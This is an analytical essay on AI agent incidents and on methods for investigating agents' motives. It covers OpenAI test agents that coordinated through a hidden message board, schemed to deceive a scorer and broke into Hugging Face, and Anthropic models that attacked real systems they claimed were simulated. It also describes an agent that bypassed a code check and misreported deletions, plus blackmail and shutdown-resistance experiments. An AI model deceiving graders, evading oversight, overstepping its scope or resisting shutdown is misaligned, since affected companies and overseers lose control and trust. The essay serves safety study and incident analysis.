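Suppose a wholesaler wants to cancel duplicate orders. A clerk misunderstands and cancels every order that resembles an earlier one, including many that customers wanted. An agent with the same instruction makes the same mistake. With invented numbers, the two compare as follows:

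| | Clerk | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly cancelled orders per minute | 0.5 | 60 |
| Minutes until someone stops it | 60 | 60 |
| Harm per order | $40 | $40 |
| Loss before repairs | $1,200 | $144,000 |
| Share that staff can undo | 90% | 50% |
| Final loss | $120 | $72,000 |

The agent's final loss is 600 times the clerk's. Speed accounts for a factor of 120, and slower repairs account for the remaining factor of five. Staff can phone 30 customers in an afternoon, but by the time they have phoned 3,600, many customers have bought elsewhere. Somebody would have to stop the agent within 30 seconds to limit it to 30 cancelled orders.

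Agents may misunderstand such instructions less often than clerks do, but in this example the agent would have to make the mistake 600 times less often than the clerk for their expected losses to be equal.

Speed raises the first factor in the formula, unattended work raises the second, and reach raises the third. An agent with access to every branch's orders can do more harm in one action than one with access to only one branch's. Irreversible actions limit how much of the damage people can undo. At PocketOS, the agent took only one harmful action, so nearly all of the loss came from how much that action could reach.

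The formula counts every harmful action equally, which is too simple when errors build on earlier errors. If the agent next uses the shortened order list to tell suppliers how much to deliver, the warehouse runs out of stock for customers whose orders the agent never touched. An agent that treats its own earlier output as fact may continue even though orders have halved overnight, a drop that a clerk might question.

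### One flaw in a thousand copies

Agents that run on the same model have the same habits, so a thousand of them will tend to make the same mistakes, whereas a thousand human clerks, whose habits differ, would mostly make different ones.

Copies of an agent that share a flaw can all fail at once. Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies, and each does a task once a day with a 1% chance of failure. If the failures are independent, about ten copies fail on a typical day, and more than 20 fail on fewer than one day in 500. But if the 1% comes from a single shared flaw that something external, such as an unusual date format, triggers on one day in a hundred, all 1,000 copies fail on that day and none fail on the others. Both cases average ten failures a day, but in the second the company has to prepare for 1,000 at once.

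Most real cases lie between these extremes. For *n* copies that each fail with probability *p*, the standard deviation of the number of failures (its typical distance from the average) is √(*np*(1 − *p*)(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)), where *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two copies. With the numbers above, it is about 3 when *ρ* = 0 and about 99 when *ρ* = 1. A correlation of only 0.1 raises it to about 32, ten times its value when failures are independent.

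A flaw shared by every copy of an agent is also easy to miss. If it has a 1% chance of appearing each day, a company that tests its agents for 50 days has a 60% chance (0.99^50) of never seeing it. When the flaw does appear, the damage is harder to repair, because a support team that can restore ten customers' data in a day can't do the same for a thousand. The flaw itself is easier to fix, though, because a single correction applies to every copy.

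The mistake with the HOME setting was presumably a shared flaw of this kind, since it came from a tendency of the model. It did not affect all users at once because it occurred only when the agent was working with a temporary folder for a user who had given it full access. Differences between users' tasks and set-ups therefore make failures less correlated, while a common update or a popular website could make them more correlated again.

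### The exposure at Meta

Damage can also spread through people. In March 2026, an agent at Meta set off a leak of sensitive data inside the company without touching the data. The Information broke the story from internal messages and an incident report, and Futurism and The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta* also describe what happened:

1. An employee posted a technical question on an internal forum.
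2. A software engineer had an in-house agent analyse the question.
3. The agent posted its answer on the forum, although the engineer had not approved this.
4. An employee followed the agent's advice, which was wrong.
5. For almost two hours, engineers had access to sensitive company and user data that they were not authorised to see.

Meta classed the event as "SEV1", its second-highest severity level. A spokesperson said that nobody had mishandled user data and that the agent "took no action aside from providing a response to a question". The spokesperson added that the employee knew they were dealing with a bot because a disclaimer identified it as one. If the engineer who acted on the advice had known better or made other checks, the exposure would not have happened.

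A person made the damaging change, as Meta says, but the agent also acted when it posted the answer. That removed a check, because the engineer who had started the agent might otherwise have noticed the error before anyone else read it. The disclaimer was a weaker safeguard, because knowing that a machine wrote an answer doesn't help a reader find the error in it.

The agent was not solely to blame. According to Engadget's *A Meta agentic AI sparked a security incident by acting without permission*, Meta's internal report mentioned additional issues behind the breach without specifying them. It is also odd that one employee could expose so much by following bad advice.

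Psychologists use the term "automation bias" for the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. The published accounts do not show why this employee believed the agent, but the harm depended on the employee's permissions, which were greater than the agent's own. A deployer who lists only the systems that an agent can change will underestimate its reach, because people with more access may act on what it writes.

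### Agents that obey the wrong people

The Meta employee trusted an agent too much, but agents can also trust the wrong people. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six OpenClaw agents email accounts, a chat server, lasting memory and unrestricted command-line access on their own virtual machines. Each agent had an owner. For two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents misbehave.

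The agents judged authority poorly and carried out most requests from people who were not their owners, unless the requests looked obviously harmful. One researcher claimed to be short of time and asked an agent called Ash for a list of recent emails. Ash gave him 124 records, mostly unrelated to him, and then the full text of nine other people's emails.

The agents also had trouble recognising which information belonged to their owner alone. One agent, Jarvis, refused to give a researcher the social security number contained in an email. When the researcher asked for the whole email instead, Jarvis forwarded it with the social security number, bank account and medical details unredacted.

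The clearest case of a disproportionate response began when a researcher asked Ash to keep a fictional password secret. Ash accidentally revealed that the secret existed, and she asked it to delete the email containing the password. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested resetting its whole email set-up, which it called a "nuclear" solution. She agreed, then confirmed when Ash asked her to. The reset cut Ash off from its mailbox. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but its owner could still see the email on the provider's website. The owner responded, "You broke my toy," and had to reinstall the mail server by hand.

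Ash asked for approval before a drastic step, as many safety guidelines recommend, but from someone who had no authority to give it. An approval step is only useful if the scaffolding can identify who is authorized to approve.

In other cases, the problem was how long an activity continued. When a researcher asked Ash to keep an eye on a file, it started two background programs with no stopping condition, reported that the set-up was complete and moved on. Two agents that a researcher had told to answer each other's messages kept going for about an hour. In another conversation, an agent called Flux mistook its own earlier messages for those of a second copy of itself and began posting its source code publicly to compare with the supposed copy. Flux took about six minutes to recover, and every new message during that time added to the false evidence.

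Shapira and colleagues were trying to break the agents and did not estimate how often agents fail. Some of their cases are closer to a person misusing an agent than to an agent misbehaving. They also let several people use one agent, which OpenClaw's security advice warns against. But the email reset didn't depend on a clever attack, since a guest who sincerely wanted her password removed could have made the same request.

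### Twelve hundred agents and an imaginary scorer

Nearly all of these mechanisms were present in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. The test used ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a given weakness in a target program to retrieve a flag. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to be isolated from the others and from the internet. The agents behind the intrusion ran mainly on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, but also on GPT-5.6 Sol.

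Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstruct these events:

- **July 8.** An agent concluded that its task was impossible. It noticed that it could leave notes for other agents in a shared store of software packages, and asked there for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board.
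- **July 9.** The agents now knew how to calculate any flag without attacking a target. However, they had read the paper on ExploitGym and thought a scorer would check their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating. They started several large projects to deceive this scorer.
- **July 10.** An agent found login credentials for Hugging Face exposed on the internet and posted them on the board.
- **July 11.** The same agent found a way to get private files from Hugging Face's servers, and hundreds of others joined in.
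- **July 12.** The agents spread further through Hugging Face's systems. At about 01:30, many of them stopped simultaneously, including all the main coordinators.
- **July 13.** Hugging Face shut out those that remained.

About 1,200 agents used the message board to send more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI writes in its technical report that the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure, saw limited internal data and downloaded four private code repositories.

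Wijk and colleagues believe that OpenAI never ran the transcript check that the agents feared, so an agent could have submitted its calculated flag and received full marks. The attack therefore rested largely on a false belief that the agents had drawn from one paper and shared on the board. Some agents agreed to submit an answer and end their runs so that the others could find out how the scorer worked and, ideally, whether it had given a pass. One of these attempts revealed part of the command that started the scorer, but the agents kept trying to deceive it. The difficulty of the tasks was another shared cause. According to OpenAI, 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board came from this group.

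*More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's initial conclusion that the agent wanted to steal the solutions to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that curiosity about the scorer was more important. They had AI agents analyse the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts, and many had further motives. When the AI analysts had to choose one main motive for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully, and they warn that the two motives were hard to tell apart.

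Fortune (2026) reported in July that, according to OpenAI, the models had not acted with malicious intent. The transcripts are compatible with this, but by the distinctions drawn earlier, they show knowing overreach rather than innocent confusion. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside the scope of their task. One reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A search of the transcripts found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

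#### How the agents influenced each other

Of the 533 agents that had used the board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% joined in. The share had been about 20% until one agent confirmed that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers, a discovery that within hours changed what hundreds of other agents did.

It is hard to separate the effects of the agents' similarity from those of their influence on one another. They understood one another's clipped messages surprisingly easily, and Wijk and colleagues suggest this may be because the agents were copies of the same or similar models. Coordinators also recruited agents near the end of their budgets for experiments that would probably ruin their runs. Some readily agreed because the results would help the group, so they were not acting only to pass their own tests.

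The agents' influence on one another sometimes restrained them. One agent found email credentials and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset. It asked the board for consent, and another agent vetoed the idea as social engineering (tricking a person into granting access). The first agent seems to have complied. Both belonged to a group that was breaking into a company at the time, so the board evidently had some norms but did not prohibit hacking.

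No single agent had to work quickly. Hugging Face recovered records of about 17,600 actions, or about 25 per participating agent over the entire attack. If most of them fell between July 11 and July 13, the whole group averaged roughly five a minute. A skilled human intruder could keep up that pace for a while, but not around the clock or in several hundred places at once.

#### How long it took to stop them

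Hugging Face needed about two and a half days to shut the agents out. An automated system that uses a language model to sort security alerts first flagged the intrusion, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). A wave of agents stopped on July 12, which also limited the damage, apparently by luck. Wijk and colleagues could not find out why these agents stopped, but suspect that something outside them ended their runs.

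From OpenAI's side, the time was much longer. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs or failed to act on them. OpenAI's own chronology includes these:

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | A team saw an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet without permission | The behaviour continued in later runs |
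| June 27 | An alert led to ExploitGym agents that were using the package store to communicate | Staff on call advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | The package store had failed under the agents' traffic, and investigators found that agents had gained administrator access | OpenAI replaced the store, tightened access and resumed testing on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert showed unusual activity inside OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI stopped the tests and on July 20 connected them with Hugging Face |

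Errors accumulated during the eight weeks between the first sign and the day OpenAI made the connection. OpenAI had trained the research model while agents had an unintended message board and internet access, and its later review found that training had reinforced the use of such channels. On July 19, agents on a different internal model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left in the package store and used them to regain administrator access. Even after one agent is stopped, another may use what it left behind to continue its activity.

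### Tightly coupled systems

The sociologist Charles Perrow offered an explanation for accidents of this kind in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which begins with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He described two properties that make a system dangerous, complex interactions and tight coupling. In a system with complex interactions, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned and that operators can't easily see. In a tightly coupled system, one step leads quickly to the next with little slack, and operators can substitute for a failed part only if the designers provided a replacement.

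A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, so when something goes wrong, people have time to improvise. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in fairly predictable ways. Perrow thought that in systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, small, ordinary failures will occasionally combine into an accident nobody foresaw. He called such accidents normal because they follow from the structure of the system, even if they are rare.

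Autonomy makes a system more tightly coupled, which leaves less time to catch an error before it spreads. An employee who reads each request before passing it on provides slack, although the system's designers may not have thought of this as a safety feature. When a company replaces that employee with an agent, the work goes faster but the slack is lost, usually without the company noticing. Adding a delay restores some of the slack, as when Railway decided that deletions should take effect only after 48 hours.

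Agents add unplanned interactions too. OpenAI used its package store partly so that agents could install software without direct contact with the internet. But the store linked agents that were supposed to be isolated and gave them a way out. Perrow had warned that safety devices can create such interactions, because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest.

Scholars of "high-reliability organisations" dispute how inevitable such accidents are, because trained crews on aircraft carriers and in air traffic control have run complex, tightly coupled operations with very few disasters. The theory is also hard to refute, since people are tempted to call a system tightly coupled once it has had an accident. But neither criticism affects the advice to add slack where a mistake would spread quickly.

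In one respect, agents are worse than Perrow's theory would predict. A valve at a nuclear plant fails by chance, and a disaster requires several unlikely failures to coincide. An agent that is blocked tries one route after another, so it can find a combination of weaknesses that would almost never coincide by chance. OpenAI similarly warns that agents can combine vulnerabilities, credentials and permissions that seem harmless when assessed separately.

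### Do permissions set the size of the loss?

Engineers who blame broad permissions for such incidents would object that autonomy doesn't determine the size of the loss either, because an ordinary script with the same permissions can delete files just as fast.

Much of the evidence suggests that agents with little autonomy can still do damage if their permissions are broad. Shapira and colleagues' agents had unrestricted command-line access but showed very little initiative. They rarely used the features that would have let them act unprompted, and they kept asking their owners for instructions even after being told to work independently. The damage they did came from modest autonomy combined with enormous permissions. At Meta, the agent wrote one forum post. OpenAI had given many of its agents a shared credential for the package store, which did not keep different users' activity apart.

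The engineers can also draw a strong argument from the formula. If permissions reduce the harm per action to zero, speed, time and the number of copies no longer matter.

A capable and persistent agent can do more damage than its initial permissions suggest, because it can gain more access as it works. OpenAI's agents began without direct internet access and ended with administrator rights at another company. By contrast, a script that is denied access stops or repeats the same error, so its permissions are a reliable guide to the worst it can do.

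OpenAI also found differences between agents with similar permissions. The longer it let an agent work, the more likely the agent was to probe its surroundings and join the message board. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, the model's tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when it ran with the instructions and scaffolding of OpenAI's commercial products. These are one company's preliminary results, and commercial scaffolding may restrict an agent in other ways. But they suggest that an agent's behavior and the time it is allowed to run unwatched affect the damage even if its permissions stay the same. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the incident was a failure of alignment as much as of security.

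Permissions and autonomy are also hard to separate in practice, because people grant broad permissions so that an agent can work alone. A user who approves every step can start with narrow permissions and add to them as needed, but one who wants the job finished overnight will be tempted to grant everything in advance.

OpenAI's repair of the package store in early July changed the architecture, but it did not work for long. A day after testing resumed, agents were leaving messages again and had found another way to the internet. On July 20, OpenAI cut its research agents off from the store completely and at first denied them all outbound network access. An engineer can fairly say that they had meant this kind of limit all along. But it also left the agents unable to install software or look anything up, which few deployers would accept in an agent they had bought to do useful work.

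## Finding out what the agent did and why

A company that wants a milder fix than cutting off all access has to know why its agents acted as they did. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, gives the example of a company that catches its agent deleting code that monitors the agent's actions. The log would show the same delete command whether the agent was only trying to speed up a slow program or was trying to escape monitoring, but a filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough only in the first case.

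### Three kinds of cause

Accident investigators rarely stop at the last mistake. One scheme used in aviation classifies causes at four levels, from the unsafe act itself up to the way the organisation works. Ezell and colleagues apply the same idea to AI agents and group the possible causes under three headings:

- System factors are the same wherever the agent runs. They include the training data, the training methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding.
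- Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vaguely worded task, a broken tool or a misleading web page.
- Cognitive errors are failures in one of four steps: noticing an input, understanding what it means for the task, deciding what to do, and carrying it out.

Cognitive errors are visible faults in what an agent writes or does. The term doesn't imply that the agent thinks like a person. These errors are the most immediate cause of the harm, but they arise from the system and its context.

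Three sets of records help investigators tell these causes apart. Activity logs contain all inputs and outputs of the model and each part of the scaffolding, including prompts, web pages, the chain of thought and tool calls. System documentation gives the exact model version and its recent changes. Tool information covers what each tool allowed, how the agent got access to it, which errors it returned, and its state before and after. In serious cases, investigators may also need access to the model itself to rerun the episode.

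Suppose the office manager asks for four boxes of paper and 40 arrive:

| Possible explanation | Kind of cause | Record that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| The shop sells paper in cartons of ten boxes, but its page doesn't mention this | Contextual (information) | A copy of the page from that day |
| The page mentions it, but the scaffolding cut off the text before it reached the model | System (scaffolding) | The full page in the scaffolding's log, next to the shorter text in the model's input |
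| The model received the full text and ordered four cartons anyway | Cognitive (noticing or understanding) | The model's input, and a chain of thought that may mention the word "carton" |
| An earlier session had left 36 boxes in the basket | Contextual (tool) | The contents of the basket before and after the order |

In every row, the agent enters the number 4 and confirms the order. An investigator with only that record would probably blame the model, although in the first two rows it never received the fact it needed. The causes can also combine, since a careful buyer would have noticed a total ten times too high, whatever was written on the page.

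Outsiders seldom get these records. Ezell and colleagues point out that the public information about EchoLeak doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the hidden commands for a trusted user's request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. Outsiders also can't judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

### Four kinds of evidence about a motive

Investigators can usually establish what an agent did. The best evidence is a log the agent could not alter, such as a cloud provider's record of a deletion. The agent's transcript is more detailed but less secure. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. Many of the agents in that incident expected a scorer to read their transcripts and set out to deceive it.

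Motives are harder to establish. Four kinds of evidence bear on them, and they deserve trust in roughly this order:

1. The agent's behaviour when investigators change a fact and run it again. This doesn't depend on how the agent describes itself, and it can contradict a proposed motive.
2. The agent's recorded actions. They certainly happened, but most actions fit several motives.
3. The chain of thought. The model wrote it before acting, so it may be part of what led to the action, but it may also omit or misstate what mattered.
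4. The agent's account afterwards. The model writes this once the outcome is known, in reply to a question that may suggest the answer.

Anthropic would rank them differently. It trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It also warns that results from re-running a model are sensitive to details of the set-up. These are fair reasons to be cautious about new methods, but researchers' experience doesn't make a model's statements about itself more accurate.

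When Anthropic tested an automated monitor on the record of one of its own incidents, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions, because the agent had described everything as a simulation in its chain of thought. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought, the monitor flagged about 50%. In another incident, the monitor would probably have missed the agent's conduct if the agent had not written in its chain of thought about the harm it had caused.

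The chain of thought is also hard to replace as a source of hypotheses. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 once invented web search results after testers planted defamatory articles about Anthropic among the real results. This looked like an attempt to protect the company. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a closer look showed that the model took the articles for planted instructions, which it had been trained to ignore. An investigator who saw only the invented results would probably not think to test that explanation.

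### A confession is generated text

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. The agent deleted his live database despite a freeze on changes. When he questioned it, it wrote that it had panicked, and it called the deletion a catastrophic failure. It also told him that rolling the database back to an earlier version wouldn't restore the data. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it restored the data.

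When a user asks an agent why it deleted something, the agent has to infer a reason from the transcript, much as any other reader would. Its answer sounds like testimony because it is in the first person, but a human witness remembers the event. The scaffolding adds the user's question to the transcript, and the model continues the text. The model can read what it wrote and did earlier, as long as this is still in its context window, but it has no dependable access to the calculations that produced the delete command. A different model with the same transcript could probably write a very similar answer.

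The wording of the question matters too. "Why did you ignore my instructions?" implies guilt, and models learn from human writing that contains many apologies in reply to such questions. "I panicked" is what an engineer might say, and nobody can check whether it was true of the agent. The agent also stated its claim about the rollback as fact, but that claim could be checked and was false. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data that he could still recover.

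Anthropic measured how much such answers depend on the question. It cut off recorded runs at various points and inserted a question, as if a person had interrupted the model. When it asked Claude Opus 4.7 whether it was authorised to attack a real company's system, the model answered yes in 75% of samples. When it then asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a live system, the model conceded every time that it had none. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers, but in 27% when Anthropic told the model its answer was a private note that the operators would not read.

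Questioning the model further didn't produce a more reliable answer. In one exchange, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was proceeding, it lowered its estimate to 1–2% and called the earlier figure a lazy hedge. When the model acknowledged possible harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, it retracted that acknowledgment in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down its actions in only 7%.

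An agent's confession can still help investigators decide what to check. The PocketOS agent wrote that it had not read Railway's documentation before deleting the volume, and investigators could use its activity log to see whether it had opened those pages.

### Changing a fact and running the agent again

To resample an episode, investigators need the message history up to the chosen point and a copy of the files as they were at that point. Live websites will have changed since, so another model may have to simulate their responses.

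*If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a small case involving Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers asked the model to add an automatic error check to a code library and then save its work. The library was already full of errors, so the new check blocked the save. In 13% of runs, the model violated its instructions by bypassing the check instead of fixing the errors. Its chain of thought often included remarks that fixing them would be a lot of work.

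The researchers tested whether this was the real reason:

- If the model was avoiding work, it should bypass the check less often when there were fewer errors to fix. The rate did fall smoothly as the researchers removed errors.
- If it had misunderstood the task, it should sometimes advise against fixing the errors when asked about the situation as an outsider. It never did.
- If it knew that the developer would disapprove and wanted to hide this, it should prefer a narrow review that would miss the workaround. It showed no such preference.

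They concluded that the laziness was real and found no substantial evidence of anything worse. They also conceded that the third test could have failed for other reasons, such as the model suspecting it was being tested.

Sometimes a detail of the prompt is the main reason an agent behaved as it did. Hopman and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.1 in a scenario where it faced deletion and could blackmail people to prevent it. When they removed a line that told the model to analyse what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals, the blackmail rate fell from 86% to 18%. Their post collects ten cases in which alarming behaviour had a more benign explanation, but they chose the cases to make that point, so the collection doesn't show how often the benign explanation is right.

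### Anthropic's four incidents

On July 30, 2026, after reviewing 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real systems in three incidents during cybersecurity exercises. It stressed that it had told the models they had no internet access, and that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. On this account, the incidents were closer to operational failures than to faults in the models. Axios reports that two of the three organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic contacted them, so nearly all the evidence came from Anthropic's records.

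On September 9, Anthropic withdrew that explanation. After examining the three incidents in depth, it found two faults in the models. The first was "biased reasoning", in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing. The second was "recklessness", a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. The Model Penal Code defines recklessness more strictly. Anthropic acknowledged that its July claims about what Claude believed were too strong, because they were based solely on what Claude had said it believed.

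It had also found a fourth incident, from January 2026, in transcripts that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity.

| Model | What went wrong in the exercise | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Credentials in the exercise gave it access to the real internet | It published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
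| An internal research model | Its target machine shut down after 24 hours | It took nearby machines for targets of other participants and broke into one |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | It could not find the flag on the intended target | It attacked a real company with nearly the same name, and in one run it downloaded user data and deleted an account |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It accidentally made its target unreachable, and the command for giving up did not work | It broke into an outside machine, collected passwords and read one person's private information |

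The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* covered the September assessment but still gave the innocent explanation of the episode, that a model had simply believed a false statement about its surroundings.

#### Did Mythos 5 believe in the simulation?

Mythos 5 had read in the exercise's documents that an employee of the fictional company regularly installed a certain software package. No package with that name existed on PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, so the model decided to publish a malicious one under that name. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution if the repository had been simulated. The model needed an email address to open an account, and it spent hundreds of steps looking for one, as well as for a phone number and, briefly, money.

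In its chain of thought, the agent kept describing all this as a simulation. At one point it noted that PyPI's use of bot defences "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it wrote that uploading to the real PyPI would be a real attack and not acceptable, then decided it was fairly confident the internet was simulated.

Anthropic showed each tool result from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding context, and asked whether it came from a real system. The copies identified 79% of the results as real. During the incident, the model clearly identified incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or 1% of its actions.

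Part of that gap is legitimate, because Anthropic had told the model in the exercise that it was offline, which gave it good reason to expect a simulation. Suppose someone starts out thinking that a simulation is 99 times as likely as the real internet, and that each clue is twice as likely to appear on the real internet as in a simulation. Seven independent clues would then make the real internet more likely (2^7 = 128), so one clue should not change that person's mind but dozens should. The clues are not fully independent, since a very good copy of the internet would also produce many of them. But a model that takes this possibility seriously should test it, and Mythos 5 never did so systematically in 1,881 actions.

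Anthropic then returned to the point just before the model committed to the malicious package and edited the tool results to look more real or more fake, for example by adding certificate details. With the more realistic results, the model wrote that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45%. If believing it was in a simulation had allowed the model to attack, weakening that belief should have made attacks rarer.

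When Anthropic made a stronger change, inserting an unambiguous statement that the host was live on the public internet, the model never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of runs it searched for a simulated way to upload it. So the model stopped when it was certain that the target was real, but not when it only thought the target might be. Recklessness fits these results better than innocent mistake or indifference to real harm. An innocently mistaken agent would have become more careful as its doubts grew, and an indifferent one would have ignored the unambiguous statement too.

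Anthropic also found what it calls a "momentum effect". It inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns followed the reminder. The model's answers to questions also changed during the run. It acknowledged a possible real-world impact in up to 88% of answers shortly after it had settled on its plan, but in close to zero by the time it published the package, hundreds of steps later.

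Finally, Anthropic applied interpretability tools, which try to read a model's internal activity. At 44 of the 234 steps where the text described the environment as simulated (19%), one tool gave a signal that it was real. The tool sometimes produces false output, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence.

#### Different reasons for similar attacks

The internal research model did more to find out where it was. It ran tests and reasoned for about 50,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), but wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. Later it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

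The re-runs make this less reassuring. When Anthropic restarted the model at that point, it backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, and it never did when a fictitious company name replaced the real one. If each further ten actions carried an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have needed about 120 more actions to have an even chance of stopping (1 − 0.945^12 ≈ 0.49). If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

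The model gave up readily when it had permission to. Anthropic added an instruction allowing the model to end a broken exercise without penalty, and restarted the model from the point where its target had disappeared. It abandoned the task within four turns in every run. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to give up eight times during its incident, but the command failed because of another configuration error.

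Opus 4.7's actions depended on what it was told about authorisation. It had written that its target was a real website with real users, but treated the site as part of the exercise because the site was reachable and the name matched. Evidence that the company had existed for years made little difference. The model acted against the target in about 67% of runs with that evidence and 69% without it. A banner stating that access was not permitted reduced the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those runs the model only read pages or data. A direct note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

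Clearly stating the scope would probably have stopped Opus 4.7, and a working way to give up might have been enough to stop the research model and the early Opus 4.6. Mythos 5 would be harder to contain, because a reminder of the scope lost much of its effect within a few turns.

Anthropic also looked for a system factor in the training of Mythos 5. It had trained two versions, one of them with exercises meant to teach limits, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that these exercises made the model lazy. Employees found the version without them much more usable, and Anthropic released that one. It now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a copy of Mythos 5 from midway through training and trained it on a broader set of these exercises. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy averaged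 about 2.8 and the released model about 4.1. Anthropic still has no definitive root cause, but nobody outside the company could have learned as much about the possible causes.

### What such tests cannot show

A dispute from 2025 shows how much investigators can learn by changing one fact. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, had models solve a series of maths problems and warned them that they would be shut down partway through. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Many people took this for self-preservation.

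Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the models were confused about whether to finish the problems or allow the shutdown. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* recounts that when they added to the prompt that the shutdown instruction had priority, the resistance disappeared. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted the clearer order too. But in further tests by Palisade, some models still interfered with the shutdown mechanism despite explicit instructions. The rate depended on how clear the instruction was and how strongly the prompt evoked self-preservation.

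Both groups may be right about different models, but neither result establishes the motive. A model might obey a clear order despite a weak preference for staying on, or resist one only to finish its maths problems. Announcing the shutdown after the last problem would be more informative, because a model trying only to complete the task would then have no reason to resist.

Resampling shows what a model tends to do, which may differ from what happened in a particular run. The banner experiment shows that authorisation affects what Opus 4.7 does, but another detail may have been decisive in the original run. An edited transcript still contains the steps the model took before the edit, so some of the harmful behaviour in a re-run may occur only because the model is continuing what it had already started. A single edit can also change more than one fact. For instance, a banner that forbids access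 to a production system also suggests that the system is real.

Anthropic tried to avoid the problem of continuation by building complete simulated exercises and running newer models in them from the start. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, Claude Opus 5 in 31% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The newer two, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so only when they had written that the environment was a simulation, which this time was true. The test therefore cannot show whether they would attack real systems, and a more realistic test would risk harming somebody.

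Language models classified the answers behind most of these percentages, and Anthropic could not check every classification by hand. It is more confident in comparisons between conditions than in any single rate, because a classifier that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions.

Another weakness of tests for concealment is that a capable model with bad aims would prefer to act where it could plausibly claim a mistake. A clean result will therefore prove less as models become more capable.

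### When the developer investigates itself

Anthropic had access to its models' training history and internal activity, and it could run them without their usual safeguards. It also had an interest in the result. In July it mostly blamed a configuration error in an environment that a partner had built. Its September assessment was much less flattering to the company, which makes the assessment more credible. But Anthropic also concluded that its newer models behave better and that current training methods can probably correct the faults, and outsiders cannot easily check either claim.

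Different investigators can reach different conclusions about the same models. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, Mythos 5 deceived a maintainer. On October 23, 2026, Anthropic published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) alongside an independent report from the institute. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the company and the institute agree that no other model in the tests behaved as aggressively as Mythos 5, but they explain its successors' better conduct differently. One explanation is improved training, which a developer would naturally prefer, and the other is that the newer models realised they were being tested.

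Anthropic also relied on its own models throughout. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the first stage of the wider search, and simulated tool results in the re-runs. A Claude investigator may share a blind spot with the model it is investigating, such as a readiness to accept that an environment is simulated. The monitor that accepted Mythos 5's chain of thought was also a Claude model.

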